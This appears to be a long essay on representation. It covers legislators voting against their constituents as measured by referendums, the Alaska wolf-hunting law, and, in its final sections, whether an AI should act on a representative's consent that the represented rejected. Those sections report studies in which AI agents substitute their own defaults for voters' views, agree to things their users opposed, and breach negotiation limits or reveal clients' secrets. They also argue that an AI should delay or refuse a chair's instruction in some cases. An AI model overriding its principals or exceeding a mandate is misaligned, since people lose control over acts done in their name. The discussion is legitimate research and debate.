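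It does not fully explain the wrong. If the gardener cuts the hedge, he damages something the households own, but nobody will think they agreed to it. If the chair signs the contract, she presents the households to the buyer as consenting when they refused. She can do this only because others treat what she does in the households' name as their own act. That gives her a reason to respect the vote, one that the gardener, the judge and the referendum voter lack even if all four fit the same row of Rehfeld's table. Rehfeld therefore shows that his three questions apply to every decision maker, but not that a representative's duty to answer them in a particular way is unrelated to representing.

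## Legislators' votes compared with their constituents' votes, 2011–2026

In the models of pandering, officials who want reelection follow public opinion when they expect voters to judge them by it. To find out whether legislators do this, researchers need to know what each district wanted on the same bill its member voted on. Miller and Stokes had only about 17 interviews per district, and the questions covered general outlooks. A referendum provides thousands of votes from each district on the law itself.

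### Two votes on one law

Twenty-three American states let citizens challenge a new state law. In California, opponents have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to 546,651 signatures in 2024. If they succeed, the state holds a referendum, and a majority of voters can repeal the law.

Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, published online in October 2025 and in the April 2026 issue of the Journal of Politics, covers 33 such laws in ten states with returns for each legislative district, on subjects including same-sex marriage, payday loans, casinos, plastic bags and dove hunting. He compared 4,192 votes by legislators on these laws with the majority's vote in each legislator's district, and counted a vote as congruent if the two matched.

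Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. They did so 79.6 per cent of the time on the 18 laws that voters upheld and 48.8 per cent on the 15 they repealed. Much of this gap arises because a majority of legislators had voted for each of the 33 laws. If most districts then rejected one, many members had probably voted against their constituents.

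High congruence does not guarantee that voters will keep a law, however. The law with the highest congruence, at 92.4 per cent, was a Californian health insurance law of 2003 that voters repealed. This could happen, for example, in a legislature with three members from equal districts, if two districts favoured a law by 51 to 49 and the third opposed it by 90 to 10. If every member voted as the district wished, the law would pass by two votes to one, although about 63 per cent of all voters would want to repeal it.

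The sample is biased because it includes only laws that somebody disliked enough to organize a petition against. Matsusaka therefore expects 66 per cent to be a lower bound on congruence across all laws, and thinks the upheld laws are more typical. This is reasonable for laws that pass, but the sample cannot include bills that most voters wanted and the legislature refused to pass, because there is no law to challenge. If legislators often block popular bills, congruence across all their decisions could be below 66 per cent.

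California offers a partial check, because it sends some measures to the voters whether or not anyone objects to them. *Does Less Income Mean Less Representation?* (Brunner, Ross and Washington, 2011) covers 77 questions on which both Californian legislators and the public voted between 1991 and 2008. In 56 cases the law required both votes, for instance because a bill issued bonds or amended the state constitution. Legislators voted with their constituents about 75 per cent of the time. This sample is probably biased in the other direction, since bond acts and constitutional amendments need two-thirds support in both chambers to reach the ballot.

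Other researchers cited by Matsusaka put congruence at 58 per cent for a set of votes in the U.S. Senate and 79.2 per cent for another group of state legislators. In Switzerland, where voters often decide on laws that parliament has passed, Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger also compared legislators' votes with referendum returns and found that female legislators voted with their constituents more often than male legislators did. In Matsusaka's American sample, women did so 67.9 per cent of the time and men 65.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

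#### The legislators voted first

All the referendums Matsusaka studied took place after the legislators' roll-call votes, usually some months later. In Brunner and colleagues' Californian data, the median gap was 187 days. Legislators therefore had to guess at an opinion that many constituents had not yet formed, and one who voted against the district's majority was not breaking an instruction. Matsusaka regards this order as an advantage, because legislators have to make the same guess on ordinary bills.

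The order also affects what the comparison measures. Early polls on ballot measures predict the results poorly, so a member who voted as the district wished in spring may have disagreed with it by November. Matsusaka suggests treating the returns as constituents' informed preferences because voters have heard the campaign by then, although a campaign can also mislead them. Burke similarly appealed to his constituents' later opinion, but he had to guess what it would be.

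Legislators may also persuade their constituents. For *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to constituents about issues on which they disagreed. The letters moved constituents' opinions towards the legislator's. Such persuasion would make legislators seem to follow their constituents more than they did. Matsusaka cannot rule it out, but thinks it unlikely here, because few citizens would have known how their legislator voted on bills that newspapers hardly covered.

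### When the member and the district disagree

A trustee who agrees with the district votes the same way as a delegate, so the overall rate of 66 per cent is weak evidence of which role legislators play. To separate cases of agreement from cases of disagreement, Matsusaka placed each legislator on a scale from progressive to conservative and classified most of the laws in the same terms. A conservative legislator was "aligned" with the district on a law restricting trade unions if the district voted to keep it, and not aligned if the district voted to repeal it.

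Legislators who leaned the same way as their district voted with it 92.9 per cent of the time, and those who did not voted with it 27.9 per cent of the time. These rates imply that more than four-fifths of the votes that matched the district's came from the first group. The pattern held for both parties. The gap was widest among legislators with strong views from districts where more than 70 per cent of voters took one side. These legislators voted with their district 98.7 per cent of the time when they leaned the same way as it did, and 6.3 per cent of the time when they did not.

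The argument may be circular, because political scientists infer a legislator's ideology partly from past votes, which may reflect pressure from party leaders or constituents. Matsusaka's main method also classified a law as conservative if Republicans tended to vote for it, so conservatives would be expected to vote for conservative laws. When he classified laws by the party of each bill's sponsors instead, legislators who disagreed with their district voted with it even less often, 15.8 per cent of the time. He also compared votes by the same legislator on different laws. A legislator was between 64 and 68 percentage points more likely to vote with the district when the two were aligned, so the result does not come from a few stubborn members in unusual districts.

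Legislators voted against their districts mainly when voters departed from their usual side on a particular question, and not generally because districts had elected members with the wrong outlook. Judged by its vote for president, a district shared its legislator's broad ideology 88 per cent of the time, and this was just as true when the two disagreed on a law. Conservative voters may want a higher minimum wage, for example, but a conservative legislator is likely to vote as conservatives usually do. South Dakota's legislature lowered the minimum wage for teenagers in 2015, and voters repealed the law. Only 30.7 per cent of legislators' votes on it had matched their districts' votes.

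These legislators resemble Mansbridge's gyroscopic representatives, whom voters control mainly by choosing who gets elected. The figures do not show that they were trustees, because a member who studies a bill and concludes that the district is mistaken casts the same vote as one who follows the party without reading it. Matsusaka's ideology scale gives both members the same position.

Brunner and colleagues found a similar effect of party when they compared rich and poor neighbourhoods. Californian legislators voted with each group about three-quarters of the time, since the two groups usually agreed. Republicans sided with their richest neighbourhoods 3 percentage points more often than with their poorest, and Democrats sided with their poorest 5 points more often than with their richest. Most of the difference in influence disappeared once the researchers accounted for the views of each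 legislator's own party voters. The constituents who lost out were mainly those whose legislator belonged to the other party.

### Whether elections make members obey

Legislators who had won by less than 10 percentage points voted with their district 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for the rest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fear of defeat made legislators follow their districts. Matsusaka explains that a one-sided district almost always elects someone who shares its views, while a divided district may elect someone who disagrees with its majority on many questions. Once he took ideology into account, the margin of victory made little difference. In one of his calculations, a member who had won by 40 points was less than 1 percentage point less likely to vote with the district than one who had barely won.

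Term limits provide another test, because legislators barred from running again cannot lose the next election. Members in their final term were 1.4 or 2.8 percentage points less likely to vote with their district, depending on the calculation, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. Congruence was lower in states with term limits, at 61.4 per cent compared with 71.3 per cent elsewhere. But many members in those states could still run again, and the states also differ from the others in other ways.

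Matsusaka found that congruence was about 17 points higher on laws that reached the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it did not cover, after allowing for ideology and other factors. When he compared votes by the same legislators, the difference fell to about 5 points and could have been due to chance. He also found some signs of party pressure. Legislators who leaned against their district were much less likely to side with it when the roll call was close, which is when party leaders most need their votes, but this pattern was weaker in his other calculations.

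Comparing safe and marginal seats could miss the effect of members' fear of losing their seats. If members overestimate how closely voters watch them, as Miller and Stokes thought, those in safe seats may be as cautious as those in marginal ones. But in that case members in their final term should have behaved differently, and they barely did.

Voters seem to penalize legislators who vote against them, but according to Matsusaka, studies typically find that the penalty is detectable but too small to be a strong incentive. He cites Hanretty, Mellon and English, who studied the British House of Commons and concluded in their article's title that members of parliament are "minimally accountable" for their stances "(and they know it)". A member who defies the district on one bill therefore risks less than Burke's defeat at Bristol might suggest, and Burke also lost for other reasons.

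Ryan (2022) reached a similar view of elections in a working paper on the U.S. Congress, using changes in district boundaries. Members matched their districts because of whom voters first elected, and did not adjust when their districts changed. Matsusaka notes, however, that most studies find sitting legislators change their votes to some extent when opinion changes, and that the prospect of re-election affects how many bills legislators sponsor and how often they attend.

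### Why a strong correlation can mislead

Most earlier research measured responsiveness, or how strongly legislators' votes vary with constituents' opinion, because researchers had no count of what each district's voters wanted on a bill. In *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, Matsusaka calculated both responsiveness and congruence for the same 4,192 votes. If responsiveness were a good substitute for congruence, chambers that scored high on one should score high on the other.

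He compared responsiveness with congruence for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs, and found that differences in responsiveness accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in congruence. The highest responsiveness was in North Dakota's Senate in 2015, when it voted to allow corporate dairy and pig farms, yet only 35.6 per cent of its members voted with their districts. That can happen when the members who vote for a law come from the districts that dislike it least. The lowest responsiveness was in California's Senate in 1998, on a law about tribal gambling, yet 75 per cent of its members voted with their districts.

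The two measures can even give opposite results. Congruence was 31 points higher on laws that voters upheld than on laws they repealed, but responsiveness was higher on the repealed laws. Earlier findings that one group of constituents has more influence than another may therefore need checking. Matsusaka's example is the well-known finding that American policy responds more to the rich than to the poor. When other researchers measured congruence instead, they found little difference, or the reverse.

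### Wolves in Alaska

In one of Matsusaka's cases, citizens had voted on the issue before the legislators did. In 1996 Alaskans passed an initiative, a law that citizens propose and vote on themselves, about hunting with aircraft. According to the ballot title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Alaska ballot measure 3 (1996)*, the measure would bar people from hunting wolves, wolverines, foxes and lynx on the same day they had been airborne. The state's game board could still allow aerial wolf control if an official declared a biological emergency. Anyone who broke the law could go to jail for up to a year.

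The Alaska Legislature soon began to loosen these rules. *An Act Relating to hunting on the same day airborne* (1999), passed over the governor's veto, widened the exception for wolf control to cover predators in general. *An Act Relating to management of game* (2000) then let people take wolves on the same day they had flown, in any area where the game board had set up a wolf control programme to protect big game. A hunter there could spot a wolf from the air, land and shoot it. Matsusaka reports that the Senate approved the bill by 14 votes to 5 and the House by 27 to 11. The governor vetoed it, and in a newsletter published by Alaska Democrats, one legislator describes joining 41 others to override him.

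Opponents collected signatures, and the law went to a referendum in November 2000. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Alaska. Ballot Measure 6* (2000), 53 per cent voted to repeal it. Voters rejected the law in 29 of the 40 House districts, and only 53 per cent of House members and 47 per cent of senators had voted as their districts did. These figures imply that 17 or 18 of the 27 House members who supported the bill represented districts that later voted against it.

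Matsusaka concludes that these members had not made an honest mistake, since voters had banned this form of hunting less than four years before. In the legislators' defence, the law lifted the ban only in areas with a wolf control programme, so voters in 1996 had answered a slightly different question. Opinion could also have changed since then, and the result in 2000 was fairly close. These points would excuse a member who had looked into what the district now wanted, but they do not show that the district had changed its mind. A member who relied on them risked misjudging the district, and could have reduced that risk by inquiring.

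The legislature had also put a constitutional amendment on the same ballot to stop citizens from proposing any laws about wildlife. It would have had less reason to want this if it believed most voters agreed with it about wolves, although some members may have worried about well-funded campaigns. Ballotpedia's *Alaska 2000 ballot measures* records that voters rejected the amendment by 65 per cent to 35.

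While 65 per cent wanted to keep the power to decide, only 53 per cent voted to repeal the wolf law. A substantial number of Alaskans must therefore have been unwilling to leave such questions to the legislature even though they did not oppose the law. Their votes fit John Page's 1789 claim that the people have the right to decide.

In 2003 a House committee took testimony on another bill about hunting on the day of a flight, and a conservation group reminded the committee of both popular votes (Alaska Legislature, 2003). In August 2008 Alaskans rejected, by 55 per cent to 45, an initiative that would have revised the ban to include grizzly bears, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Measure 2, Prohibit Airborne Hunting of Grizzly Bears Initiative (August 2008)*. A legislator who had voted for the wolf law could claim, as Burke did, that the people had come to agree. But the 2008 measure covered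 bears as well as wolves, and different people may have voted in an August election. Even if opinion had changed by 2008, that would not show that voters wanted the law in 2000.

### Mistakes about what the district wants

Few legislators can look up how their constituents recently voted on an issue before the legislature, and many have a poor idea of what their constituents think. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians what share of their constituents supported particular policies and compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district.

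Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off than Democrats. On gun control and some other issues the error exceeded 20 percentage points. Even in districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

The politicians from more conservative districts gave higher estimates of conservative opinion, but most estimates were too high. A member with this bias can respond to district opinion and still vote against the majority, much as North Dakota's senators did.

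Broockman and Skovron suspect that the bias arises partly from who contacts politicians. In a large 2008 national survey, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. Republicans were also especially likely to contact politicians of their own party. Broockman and Skovron say that if this explanation is right, the bias could shrink or reverse when other groups become more active.

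Another explanation, which does not depend on who writes letters, is that legislators may overestimate how closely the public agrees with them. Alexander Furnas studied lobbyists, government officials, media figures and other influential people who do not hold elected office. According to a Niskanen Center podcast summary, people in each group made this error, whichever side they were on. If legislators do too, some who vote on their own judgement will believe they are following their district, and would call themselves delegates even though their constituents would see them as trustees.

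It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in Matsusaka's data comes from such mistakes. He reasons that a legislator is more likely to misread a district that divides 51 to 49 than one that divides 75 to 25, so mistakes should produce incongruent votes mainly in evenly divided districts. But incongruent votes were also common in one-sided districts. Where more than 70 per cent of voters took the same side, legislators of the opposite ideology voted with that majority only 24.1 per cent of the time.

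This reasoning works well against random errors, such as those a member makes by talking to too few people, but less well against a bias that all members share. An error of 20 points would make a clear majority of 60 to 40 against a law look like 60 to 40 in favour. An error of that size should not hide a majority of more than 70 per cent, so in those districts disagreement or party loyalty probably explains most of the incongruent votes. In districts with majorities between 60 and 70 per cent, misperception is plausible, and so is disagreement or party loyalty.

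#### Telling legislators what voters think

An experiment can test whether legislators vote against their districts because they misjudge their constituents' opinions or because they disagree with them. Telling legislators what their constituents think should change their votes if they were mistaken, but make little difference if they disagree.

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) describe an experiment with New Mexico legislators. Before a special session in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote with their constituents than those who did not. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence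 that some legislators had been misreading their districts and were willing to follow their constituents' opinion once they knew it.

Alexander Coppock's later reanalysis, *Information Spillovers*, seemed to show that the effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who got the results passed them on to others. He then found an error in his computer code and withdrew the claim in a correction (Coppock 2016), since the corrected data no longer supported it. The original difference between the two halves of the legislature did not depend on his reanalysis.

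Kalla and Porter (2020) got a much more discouraging result in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 state legislators to consult an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11 per cent looked at it in the first of two experiments and 2.3 per cent in the second, and those who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. According to the Niskanen Center podcast, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them did not change their opinions on policy.

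Differences between the experiments may explain their different results. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators figures on constituents' opinions of proposals that were about to come to a vote, on which many legislators probably had no settled position. Kalla and Porter asked legislators to look up opinion on general issues, then tested what they believed rather than how they voted. Information seems most likely to change a vote when it arrives before the vote, concerns the bill itself and reaches a member who has not yet taken a side. It would probably have done little to change the votes of the Alaskan legislators, who already had the 1996 results.

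### What a vote tells an outsider

What can be inferred about a district's opinion from its member's vote depends heavily on the member's own ideology. Matsusaka estimated how likely legislators were to vote for a law, given their ideology and the share of the district that supported it. The table uses his estimates for districts where 40 per cent support the law and districts where 60 per cent do. The last two columns follow arithmetically from these estimates if both kinds of district are equally common.

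| Member's own leaning | Chance of voting yes if 40% of the district is in favour | Chance of voting yes if 60% is in favour | After a yes, chance that the district is in favour | After a no, chance that the district is opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the law | 20% | 50% | 71% | 61% |
| Neither way | 49% | 72% | 60% | 65% |
| For the law | 78% | 94% | 55% | 80% |

When a member who already favoured a law votes for it, the vote is almost no evidence of what the district wants, because the member would probably have voted yes anyway. If the same member votes no, that is fairly strong evidence that the district opposes the law, because something must have outweighed the member's own view, and the district's opposition is a likely cause. The roll-call votes that are most informative about constituents' wishes are therefore those that members cast against their own views.

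Even the strongest of these inferences would be wrong about one time in five, and the figures come from laws controversial enough to provoke a petition. A direct count is much better evidence. Someone who had seen the 1996 Alaskan returns would have learned very little more about voters' wishes from the 2000 roll call.

These percentages don't measure whether the member or the district was right. To measure representation, Matsusaka defines it as voting the way constituents would have voted, and he acknowledges that others think representatives should act as trustees. On his measure, a legislator who supported same-sex marriage against the district's wishes counts as incongruent, and so does one who opposed a popular smoking ban to please party leaders.

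Surveys offer some support for the standard Matsusaka uses, since French, Dutch and American citizens mostly said they preferred representatives who follow citizens' views, but the questions were general. Alaskans voting on the wildlife amendment faced a more concrete question, whether to keep a power they already had. Their vote is good evidence that they did not want legislators to make the final decisions about wolves.

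This does not mean they were right about wolves. Biologists could help establish whether the new law would have left more game for hunters, but people who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether more game justified shooting wolves.

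## Whether an AI should accept consent that the represented have rejected, 2025–2026

In the garden case, the households might appoint an AI system to represent them instead of a chair. The AI would then have to choose between the 70 votes and its own estimate of what would be good for the households. Alternatively, the human chair might sign the contract and ask an AI to complete the sale. The AI would then be a third party, like the buyer, and would have to decide whether to act on the chair's signature.

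Researchers have tested AI representatives, mostly with imaginary voters or small groups. There is less evidence on AI as a third party, and most of it consists of developers' general rules about whose instructions count.

### An AI in the chair's place

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores the idea that software agents could estimate what each citizen wants on every proposal, instead of leaving citizens to choose between whole party programmes. Such agents would be doing a delegate's job. But a model that can predict how a citizen would vote can also estimate whether the result would benefit that citizen, so its designers have to choose which estimate it should act on.

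Fulay, Zhu and colleagues compared the two designs in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025). They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then had four models vote on their behalf on two sets of policies. Experts disagree about the policies in the first set, such as immigration and universal healthcare, but largely agree about those in the second, such as vaccination and carbon emissions.

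As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it gave two scores from 0 to 100, one for how good the policy's passage would be for the voter and one for how good its failure would be, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers also recorded each model's default vote, which it gave when they supplied no biography and asked whether the policy would benefit society.

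They used two formulas, and the symbol α (alpha) has opposite effects in them. In one, the model gives each outcome a short-term and a long-term score, and the total is:

α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

A higher α gives short-term scores more weight in this vote. Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. If universal healthcare passed, Claude scored the result for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. If it failed, the scores were 75 and 50. The weighted totals are 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no, so the formula gives a yes vote when α is below 0.5 and a no vote when it is above. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no.

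The other formula uses the model's scores for six successive five-year periods. It counts the first score in full, multiplies the second by α, the third by α², and so on. A higher α gives later periods more weight in this vote. Suppose selling the garden scores 40 for the first five years and 60 in each later period, while keeping it scores 55 throughout. With α at 1, selling wins by 340 to 330. With α at 0.5, keeping the garden wins by about 108 to 98.

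When the researchers weighted the long term heavily, votes on the contested policies moved towards the models' own defaults.

| Votes on contested policies | Agreement with the model's default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
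| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the trustee votes depended much less on who the voter was. On policies where experts agree, the votes usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. The models' defaults largely matched expert opinion on these policies, so this improvement and the loss of differences between voters may both have happened because the models gave less weight to the voter's opinions and more to their own defaults. That helps the voter only when the defaults are right.

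Fulay and colleagues attribute the shift on contested policies to the models' inherent biases, but the scoring question may also contribute. Margaret, another imaginary voter, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension far above the alternative because she could use the money. Her views on what governments should provide hardly entered into the score. On Harel and Malchai's test, a vote for the pension represents Margaret only if the AI could justify it from her own convictions, and her need for the money may not be enough.

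The scores were not always coherent either. All of GPT-4o mini's trustee votes favoured allowing genetically modified food, but when the researchers asked about a ban instead, 97 per cent favoured that too.

All four models are old, and newer ones may do better, though within each pair the larger model shifted more on contested policies. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, a 2026 paper on Romanian legislation, reviews other simulations of political actors and reports a similar drift towards progressive positions when researchers remove the persona. The more basic limitation is that the 100 voters are fictional, so none of them ever told a model "no", and nobody can check what they want or what would be good for them.

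#### When the agent agrees and the person objects

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 British participants build AI agents that would answer questions about household energy as they would. The participants corrected a written description of themselves, compared their agent's answers with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. They and their agents then separately answered a new set of questions.

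One question was whether a company should slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power is available. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents, which had no information about the people's cars, stressed the benefits to the electricity grid. If the agents had been able to sign contracts, they would have consented to something the people they represented rejected.

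Yet 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. They had not seen the results of the separate test, and they had helped make the agent, which Fell thinks encouraged them to trust it too much. He also warns against generalizing from 12 people, whose views on unfamiliar questions may change from week to week. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. A disagreement therefore does not prove the agent wrong about what the person would think after reflection, but it is a good reason to ask the person before acting.

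People may not notice what an AI has said for them, even when they can correct it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents join debates for their users. The agents can act while the user is away, and a weekly email invites the user to review something the agent has done. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but their silence is weak evidence of consent because many may never have looked. When a user did correct the agent's profile, only later contributions changed.

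The agents on the site also resembled one another. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote unaided had an average similarity score of 0.745, where 1 means closest, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview with the user on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, however. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike.

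This matters for the argument that a well-informed representative may overrule voters. If 100 households each had their own AI and every AI recommended selling, the result would look like overwhelming support but might be worth little more than one model's opinion.

#### Keeping to a mandate

An AI can also break an instruction through carelessness. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models as negotiators for simulated clients. Each client set a price the model could accept on its own, a range in which it had to ask first, and a limit it must never cross. In some negotiations, the client tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. Across all negotiations, the model had broken at least one duty to the client in 48 per cent of agreements. Most models did this more often by revealing a secret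 than by exceeding the limit.

Liu used openly available models of moderate size, mostly without extended reasoning, so the figures may overstate how often the best systems fail. A simple program that followed careful rules succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the best model, which suggests that the task was manageable. Liu tried remedies on only one model. Giving it a checklist of duties made no clear difference. Separate code that checked binding steps removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements, but did nothing to stop the model from revealing secrets. An association that appointed an AI chair would do well to give its secretary, rather than the AI, the power to release a signed contract.

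Many people seem to want this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks. In their written answers, they favoured letting AI do much of the work while people kept the power to approve it or make the final decision. Fell's participants also preferred at first an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, though some expected to give it more freedom as they came to trust it.

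An AI chair that knows about the 70 votes should therefore refuse to sign. It may be right about the wall, and it should show the households the surveyor's report and ask whether they want to vote again. But the evidence gives the households little reason to think that its judgement of what is good for them would be independent of the model's leanings, or that they would notice in time if that judgement went wrong.

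### What developers' rules settle

Now suppose the chair is human and a law firm uses an AI system to complete property sales. The chair uploads the contract she has signed and asks the AI to register the buyer as the new owner. Her files include the minutes of a meeting at which 70 households voted against the sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should treat instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* centers on a "chain of command" that gives different levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) warns that a third party may mislead the model, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. It asks the model to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intentions, ask questions where appropriate,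 and control side effects.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests Claude should consider. In the law firm's case, the firm and the chair are principals, and the households seem to belong to the second group. The minutes are a document, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information, not as commands. Claude therefore need not obey the minutes, but it should take account of the information in them.

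Both schemes decide between people who give an AI orders, and the chair doesn't fit neatly into either because she is giving an order in the households' name. If she is the client, the households are outsiders who dislike what she is doing. If the association is the client, the minutes record the client's own refusal, and the chair is an agent who may be exceeding her authority. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", but the AI still needs to find out whether the sale is within the chair's purview.

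Neither scheme's ranking of instructions settles what an AI should do when a representative gives consent that the represented have plainly rejected. The experiments by Liu, Fell, and Low and colleagues did not put an AI in that position. The choice between accepting the consent, refusing it and asking further questions therefore has to rest on argument and on comparisons with human third parties.

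### Accepting the chair's consent

The first argument for accepting the chair's consent is that the households elected her, not the AI. If the AI refuses to register the sale, it is judging how well she does her job, and it may misunderstand what the vote meant. One developer's model may also serve thousands of associations, so a mistake in its view of representation would affect all of them, while a human clerk's mistake would affect only a few.

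The households can also dismiss the chair or go to court, and a court can hear both sides. Legislatures rely on a similar division of labour. In Matsusaka's sample, legislators voted against their districts about a third of the time. A clerk who refused to record those votes would have more power than the legislators.

A critic can reply that the clerk records the members' votes because the members have a free mandate, which the households may not have given their chair. An AI that refuses because of the minutes need not judge whether the sale is wise, since the garden's owners have already decided that. Calling the AI neutral if it registers the sale is also odd, because its action transfers the garden. A human buyer who knew about the vote could not normally rely on the chair's apparent authority, and having an AI read the minutes for him should not improve his position.

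The remedies may also come too late, because the new owner may have cut down the trees before the households dismiss the chair. The argument for accepting her consent is therefore strong only where the households left the final decision to her or where a mistake would be easy to reverse.

### Refusing because the represented said no

A stricter rule would have the AI refuse whenever it knows that most of the represented rejected the act. Third parties rely on a representative's consent because it normally stands in for the consent of people who are absent, but it no longer gives them that assurance once those people have said no themselves. The AI could follow this rule without forming an opinion about the surveyor's report or the value of gardens. If it refuses wrongly, the households still own the garden and may be able to sell it next month, whereas they may never get the garden back after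 a wrong sale.

However, if the statutes make a vote advisory, the chair keeps their authority even when an outsider knows about the vote. An AI that treated such a vote as a veto in order to respect the members' wishes would override their rules, because it would impose an imperative mandate where they had adopted a free one.

A general rule of refusal would also apply to much more than gardens. An AI that helped a parliament publish its laws would have to look for opinion polls before publishing each one, and anyone who could organize a poll could delay a law. Even in the garden case, a refusal can be hard to reverse, because the buyer may withdraw or the wall may fall on somebody while the association looks for money to repair it.

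### Asking, confirming and delaying

Before the AI registers the sale, it could tell the chair that the minutes record 70 votes against and ask why she is going ahead. It could also check who has the power to sell, and put off the transfer until it has an answer.

The AI needs to check the chair's reasons and her authority separately. She may explain that the households voted again last week, which would change the case, or that repairs have become unaffordable. The second explanation might satisfy Pitkin's formula, but it wouldn't give her the power to sell. To check her authority, the AI needs the statutes and, like a human buyer, confirmation from someone else.

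Waiting makes sense even if the chair is probably telling the truth. Suppose a week's delay has a one in ten chance of losing a sale that would leave the households £50,000 better off. Suppose also that an unauthorized sale would cost them £200,000 to reverse. If the chair has authority, waiting costs them £5,000 on average. If she lacks it and a week is long enough to find out, waiting saves them £200,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she lacks authority is above about 2.5 per cent, and 70 recorded votes against the sale should put it well above that.

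The main objection is that asking only postpones the decision. A dishonest chair can prepare a convincing story, and delay favours whoever wants things to stay as they are. Opponents of a lawful sale could defeat it by raising doubts until the buyer gave up. An AI that questioned every hedge-trimming contract would also be useless to the association.

Given these problems, the AI should start an inquiry only when it has clear evidence of rejection and the act would be hard to undo. It should name the document that would settle the matter, so that the chair knows what to produce, and pass the case to a lawyer at the firm by a fixed date. If nobody can show by then that she may sell, the AI should not register the transfer. This burden fairly falls on the chair, because she wants to act in the households' name and can easily get their statutes. With those limits, asking is better than a fixed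 rule of accepting or refusing, because the same 70 votes can have different effects under different statutes.

### Four versions of the garden vote

#### An advisory poll

If the statutes let the chair sell land and describe meeting votes as advice, the AI should mention the 70 votes, confirm that the statutes are current, and suggest that she explain herself to the households before the transfer. If she still wants to go ahead, it should register the sale.

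She may be treating the households badly. But they adopted statutes that leave the decision to her, and they can change the statutes or replace her. If the AI blocked the sale because it disliked how she used her discretion, it would be taking over a power the households gave her. Evidence that the buyer had bribed her would be different, because her power to sell the garden for the households does not include selling it for her own profit.

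#### A vote the rules make binding

If the statutes allow a sale only when a majority approves it at a meeting, the AI should refuse to register the transfer, however good the chair's reasons are. The surveyor's report might persuade the households to vote differently, but it cannot replace their vote. The AI can still help the chair by summarizing the report, drafting a notice for a second meeting or finding a builder to prop up the wall in the meantime.

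*Votiverse* (2026) describes a voting platform with such a rule built into its software. Members can let a delegate vote for them on a subject, but anyone who votes directly on a proposal automatically takes back their delegated vote on it. If all 100 households had delegated their votes to the chair and 70 then voted against the sale, she would have at most 30 votes to cast in favour. The platform would already have counted both her consent and their refusal, so an outsider would not have to compare the two.

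Few associations have such software, and a vote count can't settle every dispute. Someone still has to decide whether the proposal that was voted on describes the contract presented to the buyer.

#### An old vote overtaken by events

Suppose the households voted 70 to 30 in March against selling, and the wall collapsed in September. The chair tells the AI that nobody would vote the same way now. She could be right, but even if all the supporters stayed in favour, 21 of the 70 opponents would have to change their minds to produce a majority for selling. If the collapse persuaded one opponent in five, 14 would switch and the sale would still lose by 56 to 44. If it persuaded two in five, 28 would switch and the sale would win by 58 to 42. The AI can't reliably tell which of these happened by looking at the minutes and a photograph of the rubble.

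If the vote was binding, it remains in force until the households change it, so the collapse is a reason to call another meeting. The danger may justify urgent action, such as fencing off the rubble, which can be done without a sale.

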